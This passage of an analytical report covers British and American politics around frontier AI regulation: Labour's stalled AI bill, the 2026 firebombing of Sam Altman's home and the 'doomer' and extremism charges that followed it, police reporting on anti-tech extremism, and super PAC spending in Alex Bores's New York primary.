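Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Seven months later the government hadn't even published a consultation, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported.

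In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs supported it. According to lgonza, the Commons had not considered the amendment by May. The bill had reached the Lords by October, and Downing Street's summary of it that December does not include this power.

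Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. He abolished the separate technology department and, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports, gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet meetings for the first time. But the government's 7 September update on AI listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator because of its worries about human rights, a much broader concern than ControlAI's.

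In October, Narayan told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that he had announced "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

Burnham used stronger language on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that AI was close to improving itself without human direction and that the world was at a "tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his response: a Cabinet committee on AI, £500m to test models and strengthen cyber defences, and an international agreement that he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He asked the AI companies to be transparent and to work with the AI Security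 Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, but announced no law requiring them to do so.

Lobbying is one possible reason for the delay. In official records for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. In the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, against 28 for all non-industry groups combined. lgonza concedes that ministers have good reasons to meet companies and that ControlAI mostly sought out backbenchers, so the figures show unequal access but not that it changed a decision. An NHS clinician in a focus group for *UK Compass* was less cautious, saying Labour's position "was written by the tech industry that they're regulating".

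Britain's dependence on American models may matter as much, because a government that has to ask Washington for models to test has a reason to hesitate before regulating the companies that make them. The White House had barred British access to the latest models until Narayan lobbied for a reversal, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

### Why the language is milder

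Harsh labels seem rarer in Britain, though much of the evidence comes from the campaign's own accounts and from friendly reporters. None of the ministers quoted above called ControlAI a cult or its supporters doomers. An unnamed communications leader in the technology industry told Teneo about "the people who are trying to stop a science-fiction scenario", which is dismissive but much milder than "extremist". The word "doomer" is used in Britain too, however. Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* said in 2025 that Narayan was "certainly not a 'doomer' himself", although he took catastrophic risks seriously.

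Labour's manifesto is probably part of the explanation, because it promised binding regulation and a minister who called that extreme would be attacking the party's own promise. Support from several parties helps too, and García Martínez found that a member's party made little difference to how a meeting went. But cross-party support can't be enough. American advocates had support from both Sanders and Bannon, but the administration there, unlike Labour, opposed regulation, and officials insulted the advocates anyway.

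The AI Security Institute also makes the subject respectable. Burnham could attribute his warning about loss of control to the government's own scientists. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the American equivalent's budget at about $10m a year, roughly an eighth of the institute's. But the United States already had such a body when Sacks began his attacks, so an institute gives advocates little protection if the government doesn't want to listen to it.

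British election law caps what outside groups may spend on a campaign at a tiny fraction of the $100m with which Leading the Future started, so a British investor couldn't legally build a similar network to attack advocates of AI regulation. The caps don't cover lobbying, however, and companies that meet ministers several times a week have little need to attack their critics in public.

The mildness of the signed statement is a weaker explanation, because SB 1047 was also modest and its opponents still called it science fiction. The more important difference may be that SB 1047 was close to becoming law. ControlAI has drafted a full bill and given it to Downing Street, but the government hasn't adopted it, so British companies have not yet had a frontier AI bill to oppose.

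## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the charge of violent extremism, April 2026 onward

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set an outside gate on fire but injured nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old who had allegedly written about humanity's "impending extinction" by AI. Before the attack, most people who called safety advocates extremists were objecting to their beliefs or demands. After it, they could also cite an act of violence. Two days after the attack, a White House adviser blamed "the doomers" for it.

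### What prosecutors allege

The suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, lived in Spring, Texas, where he worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, the U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, attacked the house, and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

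They also say he was carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", in which he called for killing AI executives and investors, admitted trying to kill Altman, and asked others to join him. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes his reasoning that anyone who urges others to kill "must lead by example". If he wrote this, he had a political motive, whatever his state of mind.

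The federal charges against Moreno-Gama are attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carry maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. California's charges are more serious. Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with*, report that the district attorney accuses him of trying to murder Altman and a security guard. Including related charges, he could face 19 years to life in prison. Neither set of charges includes terrorism. The US attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

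Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* reports that she also accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into an attempted murder case to win a billionaire's support.

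In June, police were investigating whether he had help. They wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), though such a call is only slight evidence of a plot.

At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment in place of prosecution, but Ward said the defence was not pursuing it for now. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, which tests whether the evidence justifies a trial, for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). No court had tested the evidence about his intentions or sanity when commentators began arguing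 about what had driven him.

### His contact with PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama had been afraid of AI for some time. On Discord, an online chat service, he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes his posts describing AI development as "a race to the grave". In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

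Some online commentators called him a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI replied in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None called explicitly for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him about it. He held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns.

PauseAI banned him after the attack. It also disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, and that colleagues stopped the moderator once they realised investigators might need the messages. Most of this is the group's own account. But the Justice Department's announcement doesn't link him to any organisation. Ward described him as someone who had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures", which doesn't contradict PauseAI's account, since a person can post about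 a cause without joining a campaign.

His contact with Stop AI, several months before the attack, was briefer. According to the group, he introduced himself on its public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" When members told him firmly that it would, he stopped posting.

### Two shootings

Journalists often mentioned the firebombing together with two shootings. A few days after the firebombing, someone in a passing vehicle appeared to fire a gun towards Altman's property. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* treats this as a separate, second attack and does not connect the gunfire with a fear of extinction.

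The other shooting happened in Indianapolis before the attack on Altman. Someone fired 13 rounds at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had backed a proposed data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". The note suggests a local motive. Residents elsewhere object to data centres mainly because of electricity bills and noise. As of 14 April, the police had given no details of a suspect or a motive, according to *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

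The same report cites the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence. In one year, the group had counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Axios concluded that there was "no clear trend" of AI-related violence. That was a fair reading in April, and it would have been a mistake to attribute all these incidents to one movement.

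### Who blamed whom

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who had earlier attacked the "AI safety industrial complex", posted on 12 April: "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." In American law, speech is incitement only if the speaker means it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. A general warning about extinction doesn't meet that test, so Krishnan's accusation makes sense only as a moral one. He didn't say which "doomers" he meant.

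Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI but did not name a side.

Altman responded more mildly than Krishnan, although he was the target. Within hours he published a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to discourage another attack. He asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but also wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

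Altman also suggested that a critical New Yorker profile may have played a part, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). The timing makes this doubtful, because the profile appeared in the week of the attack. Moreno-Gama had checked into a San Francisco hotel that Monday, according to Maxwell, and his posts about extinction were months older.

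Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better’*, quotes him describing two extremes: one promises everyone a life of painting watercolours by the beach, and the other is "the doomers", who have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". That description fits poorly, because their main fear is of machines. Lehane did admit that the industry had explained itself badly. If alarming talk is irresponsible, the criticism also applies to AI executives, who have often talked this way. Angelo's article begins with forecasts of mass job losses from Amodei and from Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman.

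Several people on X made the same point to Krishnan. Altman himself had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

When Fortune published the Associated Press report on Moreno-Gama, its headline called him "a 20-year-old AI doomer", though the word "doomer" does not appear in the report. The headline described his alleged beliefs accurately, but it used the same word for a man accused of attempted murder that the press and officials were using for lawful campaigners and company executives.

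### The advocates' replies

The main groups condemned the attack quickly. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), published the same day. Applause for the attack came from outside these groups. Angelo found comments on Instagram and TikTok demanding the suspect's release, from users with no evident tie to any campaign.

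PauseAI called the attempt to discredit the movement "as opportunistic as it is wrong". It also argued that organised protest makes violence less likely, because frightened people with no peaceful way to act end up alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama's case supports only half of it. Both groups rebuffed him when his language worried them, so they did urge restraint. But he had access to PauseAI's lawful campaigns for two years and never joined one.

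Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the news broke. She told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that critics had "smeared" her group by connecting it with the attack. She said her group vets its volunteers and that Moreno-Gama had posted on a global server separate from the channels her group uses to organise.

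### Stop AI and the alarm of November 2025

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after leaving PauseAI. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, explaining that they wanted to break the law as a form of protest. Such civil disobedience is open and nonviolent, and people who practice it usually expect to be arrested. Reichstadter had done it for other causes, including in 2022, when he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

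At Stop AI, Reichstadter and Kirchner joined protests aimed at OpenAI. Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In November 2025 the group made national news when a member of its legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena on a theatre stage. The following month Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. These actions were disruptive and some were allegedly illegal, but none were violent.

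In November 2025, people phoned the police to report that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people", and OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place. Earlier, during a dispute within the group, Kirchner had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of its leaders, and had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Kirchner then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

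Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, which counts in its favour. It also says it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism". That is true of its policy but harder to say of Kirchner, if the allegations are right.

Kirchner's case supports the movement's critics more than Moreno-Gama's does. Moreno-Gama was a stranger who posted on public forums, while Kirchner helped found a campaign and had spent years among people who preached nonviolence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose work Sacks used to attack the movement's donors, called the November alarm one of the warning signs that had been "there all along".

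### From extinction to violence

The strongest argument against the advocates doesn't require any of them to have called for violence. It runs like this.

1. If a few companies succeed in building superintelligence, everyone will die.
2. They may succeed within a few years, and the people in charge of them are easy to identify.
3. Governments won't stop them in time.
4. It is right to use force against a few people to stop them from killing a great many.

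Yudkowsky asserts the first claim, other advocates give short deadlines, and many despair about governments. Most people accept something like the fourth claim, at least when a gunman is firing into a crowd. A listener who believes all four could decide to attack an executive without having a fanatical temperament.

Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk. After the attack, he thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but conceded that arguments about such high stakes "can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action" and said that preventing radicalisation required active effort.

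He was right to call it a misinterpretation. Force in defence of others is justified only if it is likely to prevent the harm, and the argument omits that condition. Killing an executive would leave his company, its chips and its competitors in place. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide shutdown because he thinks any laboratory could cause the disaster. An attack on one house does not bring a treaty closer, and probably makes one less likely. The FBI responded to this attack by promising to protect "our nation's innovation leaders", and the White House used it to discredit people asking for regulation.

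If violence makes an international agreement less likely, then by the advocates' own beliefs it increases the danger. A desperate person therefore couldn't justify it by saying that a tiny chance of safety is better than none, because it wouldn't offer even that chance.

That answer still depends on a political forecast, which a frightened 20-year-old may get wrong. So it matters that Covarrubias also gave an answer that needs no forecast, that violence is wrong "regardless of what cause someone believes they're serving". Few people hold so strict a rule without exceptions, and an advocate who says that everyone's life is at stake seems to be describing the best possible exception. The best defence of the rule is that people who believe they have found an exception are usually mistaken, and that nobody could live safely among neighbours who each acted on their own estimate of the danger.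 Yudkowsky draws a similar distinction when he defends air strikes by governments but rejects private violence.

### Warnings about other disasters

If predicting mass death makes a speaker responsible for a listener's crime, then people who warn about climate change or nuclear war are responsible for their listeners' crimes too. Nuclear war is the closer comparison, because climate change does its harm more slowly. A nuclear war could begin within minutes, and a fairly small number of officials and contractors build and control the weapons. The image of midnight in Moreno-Gama's post was already familiar from the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used to warn about nuclear war since 1947.

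Nuclear campaigners have warned the public for decades that civilisation could end at any moment, and very few have attacked anyone. Some have broken the law, such as the Plowshares activists who hammered on missile parts at a Pennsylvania factory in 1980, but then waited for the police. The comparison with AI campaigners is imperfect, because nuclear campaigners could watch governments negotiate arms treaties, while AI campaigners have no treaty to point to. Someone who sees no lawful remedy may be more dangerous than someone who sees a slow one. If so, it would be safer to listen to safety advocates than to shame them into silence.

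However, it is fair to judge advocates by how they speak. John Sherman's remark about burning laboratories down was reckless even if he meant something else. Giving a probability, explaining the reasons for it and naming a bill to support is quite different. If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it would also lead to deaths, and that possibility is missing from Krishnan's accusation.

### Does the rhetoric cause violence?

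Weiss-Blatt mainly claims that rhetoric can influence what listeners do, which can be true even when the speaker is blameless. She told Goldman that young, anxious followers can be "radicalized by apocalyptic AI rhetoric, even without explicit calls for violence". She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore speaks of an urgent timeline towards possible extinction, though she acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence.

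Moreno-Gama's case can't settle this. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reasonably concludes from his writings that fear of extinction by AI likely drove him. But if he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, illness may be why he attacked anyone, with the debate about AI influencing only his choice of target.

The belief is common and rarely leads to violence. Many researchers in AI Impacts' surveys share it to some degree, and some people who hold such views work at the companies they fear. The belief is therefore a very poor predictor of violence, but it could still have a small effect, because a message that reaches millions of people could move just one of them to violence.

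Likewise, most religious groups that expected the end of the world have preached or waited. A few have killed, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum had little in common with an open Discord server, because its members lived under the control of a leader they regarded as holy.

Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has tracked a rise in the number of Americans who tolerate violence against officials or corporations in support of their beliefs. He said that violence related to AI wouldn't surprise him. On this view, AI executives are becoming targets partly because public figures in general are.

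Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it was easy to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the campaigns. He cited the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who, in his account, objected to how machines were disrupting their lives and turned to violence after nobody listened. Lubrano and Weiss-Blatt both expect fear of AI to produce some violence. Weiss-Blatt would hold the people who spread the fear responsible, while Lubrano worries more about the people who dismiss it.

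### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

American police had warned of extremist attacks on data centres before anyone attacked Altman's home. Late in 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, part of the Philadelphia Police Department, sent other agencies a bulletin on the threat, which The Intercept published on 1 June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the police had monitored social media posts criticising data centres and judged that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" the buildings with physical attacks or cyberattacks.

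WIRED had obtained a much larger set of documents, which GigaLaw's *Law Enforcement Focusing on New Threats from Anti-Tech Extremists* describes as more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* links the reports to officials' concern about public anger over AI, data centres and lost jobs.

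In the most quoted passage, analysts at New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that AI may cause disorder within five years, and that big protests, especially in large cities, may then turn into unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity".

Police have reason to study the threat. Someone shot at a councillor's home, and security agencies could hardly ignore a man accused of carrying a list of executives to kill. The Counter Extremism Project argues in *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* that counterterrorism specialists have thought a lot about how extremists might use AI but too little about AI as a target. The word "violent" also limits the official term, at least formally.

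But the agencies haven't kept to that limit. Tom's Hardware objects that they seem to put different ideologies, ordinary worries and even online trolling into one broad category, and reports critics' fear that this could lead to surveillance and criminalisation of peaceful opponents. The Philadelphia police were watching lawful criticism. The New York analysts described protest as a stage on the way to violence, but they wrote only that this "may" happen, so nobody can prove them wrong.

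The number of people affected could be very large. A Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre nearby. Someone who complains online about the noise from one has no more connection with a firebombing than a member of PauseAI does.

The New York and Philadelphia passages are about unrest and data centres, not warnings of extinction, so they are weak evidence that the police regard safety advocates as a threat. New York's analysts had mass protests in mind, whereas the advocates' marches are small.

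## Alex Bores and the New York primary, June 2026

Between December 2025 and June 2026, the super PAC network Leading the Future spent about $8m to keep Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator from Manhattan, out of Congress. Bores had co-written New York's frontier AI law. Much of what the network said about him is on record, so the race is a fairly direct test of whether companies and investors pay to have advocates of AI risk regulation called extremist.

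Bores, who is 35, worked for four years at Palantir, a data company whose customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district covers central Manhattan and has the country's highest income per head, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). It is so Democratic that winning the primary in effect means winning the seat.

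### What the RAISE Act requires

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large AI developers to publish their safeguards and report serious safety incidents. The safeguards concern "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people, for example through an engineered virus (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). Companies that don't comply face civil penalties from the state attorney general, according to Common Dreams. The law doesn't pause AI development and, like California's SB 53, is among the mildest measures that safety advocates demand.

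According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, Bores consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill and removed a requirement for outside safety audits that he says the industry refused to accept. Leading the Future opposed the original bill but accepted the modified version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson and one of Bores's rivals in the primary, called the law "watered down".

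Bores and his co-sponsor, state senator Andrew Gounardes, made their case without relying on extinction. In a July 2025 statement, they cited Sam Altman's own warning that AI was becoming a serious aid to making biological weapons (Gounardes 2025, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*).

Bores's plans for Congress went further than the RAISE Act but did not include a shutdown of AI development. He wanted transparency rules for safety testing, protections for children and a tax on companies' use of AI, according to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*. Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* also reports a plan for direct payments to Americans whose jobs AI replaces. Investors might well dislike the tax, but developers could comply with all of these measures and still train larger models.

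### Leading the Future and the crypto precedent

Most of Leading the Future's money comes from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity also backed it. Journalists often loosely call the network OpenAI's, but the company has distanced itself from Brockman's support.

The network uses one group, Think Big, in Democratic races and another, American Mission, in Republican ones, so that a message to Democrats doesn't come from a visibly Republican group. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, pays for issue advertising, which promotes a policy without asking anyone to vote for or against a candidate.

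Its founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry punished hostile politicians in 2024. Josh Vlasto, who leads the network with Zac Moffatt, had been an adviser to Fairshake, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) lists what Fairshake spent against its main targets: $40m against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10m against Katie Porter, who was running for the Senate in California, and $2m against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost, and the spending may also have deterred politicians whom Fairshake never attacked from opposing crypto.

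Piper argues that the method doesn't suit AI. Few voters care about cryptocurrency, she says, so an attack doesn't hurt that industry's public standing, but many Americans are starting to care intensely about AI and may side with the person under attack. There is some evidence against her claim about AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a survey by Blue Rose Research in which AI had gained more importance for voters than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. Piper's article, which called the plan a failure, also came out on 22 June, the day before the primary.

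Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes Vlasto and Moffatt warning of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment". When Bores entered the race, they accused him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that they said would handcuff the whole country.

### Public First and Bores's other backers

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, formed Public First in the autumn of 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Like its opponent, it has a Democratic arm (Jobs and Democracy PAC), a Republican arm (Defending Our Values PAC) and a nonprofit (Public First Action). In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20m contribution to the nonprofit. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), a few employees of Anthropic and Adobe also gave directly to the Republican arm.

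Vlasto said Anthropic and the "dark-money groups" it funds were trying to send Bores to Congress. Carson replied that Public First had raised $30m from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. He called the contest a fight between "two philosophical movements" that both have wealthy supporters. If his figures are right, Anthropic had supplied about 40% of the first $50m. But a nonprofit of this kind doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't easily check where the rest came from.

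Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, set up a super PAC called You Can Push Back. He told the Associated Press that he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". Two smaller groups, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance, also paid for messages supporting Bores. Dream NYC (2026) reported receiving $801,500 between 1 April and 3 June.

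People at several AI companies donated to Bores, so the race was not simply a fight between two companies. In an early June count, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed $186,000 in donations to him from Anthropic employees, $73,800 from Google employees and $57,500 from people at OpenAI.

Many of Bores's earliest supporters backed him because they were concerned about existential risk. *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, posted as he launched his campaign, called donating to him one of the best opportunities its writer had seen for reducing that risk. It asked readers to give on the first day, when donations would help him most. In April 2026, *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* repeated that such donations were among the most cost-effective its writer had ever seen.

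### What the advertisements said

Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on its first attack ad, in December 2025. In it, the group argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". This was an ordinary attack on Bores's AI policy, because it accused him of harming the economy.

Its second ad, in January, was about ICE rather than AI safety. According to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), Think Big recorded $326,000 in spending on the television and digital ad, which said Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". The accusation was especially likely to hurt a Manhattan Democrat because federal agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis.

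Bores's lawyers sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the ad false and defamatory. He worked at Palantir while it held a contract with ICE, but he says he never worked on that contract and left over the company's immigration work. City & State notes that the controversy had begun well before he left. It was odd for a network that had taken Lonsdale's donations to attack anyone over Palantir. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big.

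Reporters describe five main lines of attack during the campaign.

| Attack | Subject |
|---|---|
| The RAISE Act would help create a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws | AI policy |
| Bores is anti-AI and in favour of regulation | AI policy |
| He made money from technology for ICE | Work at Palantir |
| He has ties to the donor network of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto founder | Donors |
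| Corporate interests have "bought and sold" him | Donors |

Two of the five messages concerned Bores's position on AI, and the other three did not. This is a count of messages, not of individual leaflets or broadcasts, and the first two may overlap. The second comes from The Verge, which describes mailers and ads that highlighted his authorship of the RAISE Act. Grigera Naón (2026), in *The Industry That Shared SBF’s Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name*, reported the attacks over Bankman-Fried in March. The last message comes from a Think Big commercial that ran during a televised debate in June.

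In the wording that reporters quote, these ads don't call Bores an extremist or a doomer. The closest evidence that the word "doomer" reached voters comes from his own campaign. *Consider Supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal for donations and volunteers, quotes the campaign mocking Think Big for mailing complaints from "tech Twitter" to people "who have never heard the word 'doomer'". This suggests that some mailers used the word, though the campaign was joking and didn't quote a mailer. The same post claims that the ads avoided AI safety because the industry's position was so unpopular. That is wrong about the December ad, but it may help explain why the later ads changed the subject.

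Outside the ads, the network did use the label. Vlasto told City & State in January that Bores was handing oversight of AI to Albany bureaucrats "to appease his ideologically motivated doomer supporters". The Associated Press reported that Leading the Future "describes his views as extreme", but did not quote the network.

Vlasto's phrase has some basis, given who was raising money for Bores, but not all of these supporters were especially pessimistic. *Consider Supporting Alex Bores* puts the chance of human extinction from losing control of AI at about 2%. When AI Impacts asked researchers a somewhat broader question, the median answer was 10%.

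Political money paid for the extremist label in this race, but mostly in messages to reporters. Leading the Future employed people who talked about doomers and extreme views, but it spent far more on telling voters about ICE and corporate donors. The audience probably explains much of the difference. Democrats in Manhattan were unlikely to turn against a candidate for being too strict with technology companies, and many wouldn't have known what a doomer was. The group might have run different ads in a Republican district.

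Bores's Democratic rivals didn't call him extreme either, but attacked him as a friend of the industry. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that in the June debate Micah Lasher, another state legislator, brought up the money from Anthropic and Larsen, and that Schlossberg called Bores's regulation "a dream come true" for tech companies. This is the charge of regulatory capture again, but from candidates who also wanted AI regulated. Safety advocates are usually criticized both for having wealthy backers and for being extreme, and the first criticism was much more useful in a Democratic primary.

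One ad from Bores's supporters featured a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC "funded by Trump's megadonors" and designed to destroy Bores. Bores called his opponents "AI oligarchs". Both sides seem to have decided that Manhattan Democrats would react more strongly to Trump and billionaires than to any argument about frontier models.

### How much each side spent

Super PACs have to report their spending on candidates to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The early June column below comes from Transformer's count of those reports, and the later column combines several press and FEC-based figures.

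| Group | Position on Bores | By early June | Later total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against | $4.17m | About $8m |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For | $3.01m | About $15m |
| You Can Push Back (Larsen) | For | $1.90m | $3.3m |
| Dream NYC | For | $0.58m | No later figure |
| Guardrails Alliance | For | None listed | At least $0.29m |

News reports put spending against Bores at about $8m, but their figures for spending in his favor range from $10m to $19m, mainly because they counted on different dates and included different groups. On primary day, The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reported $10m in spending by the Anthropic-affiliated PAC alone. After the result, NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending at roughly $13m.

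WYSU's report, updated in July, puts combined spending by the two company-linked networks at more than $23m. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8m leaves about $15m for Public First, the figure in the table. Larsen's $3.3m brings the total spent in support of Bores above $18m, and a smaller group can account for the rest of the "nearly $19 million" that the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) attributes to three PACs. WYSU also puts spending by all AI and tech groups on both sides at more than $29m, about $2m more than these figures add up to. Late filings or a broader definition of a tech group may explain the gap.

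Much of the growth came in the final week. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, a database of FEC filings, lists about $3.6m from Jobs and Democracy for 15 to 18 June, compared with $70,738 from Think Big, all of it for mail. Six of the Jobs and Democracy entries are for exactly $294,142. They may be separate instalments, or the committee may have reported some purchases more than once. If it did, the totals for Bores could be too high by a million dollars or more, but his side would still have outspent Leading the Future by about two to one.

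### Why the result is hard to read

Lasher won on 23 June with about 39% of the vote, and Bores came second with about 35%. Schlossberg was a distant third.

Bores's defeat was a victory for Leading the Future, but the winner, Lasher, did not share its views. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. The network endorsed none of Bores's rivals, perhaps because none of the leading ones agreed with it. A voter who cared only about regulating AI could have chosen Lasher, so the 39% can't count as votes against regulation.

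Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He was endorsed by Governor Hochul and by Nadler, for whom he used to work. He had also worked for Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, who backed a super PAC that spent $10m promoting him, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win.

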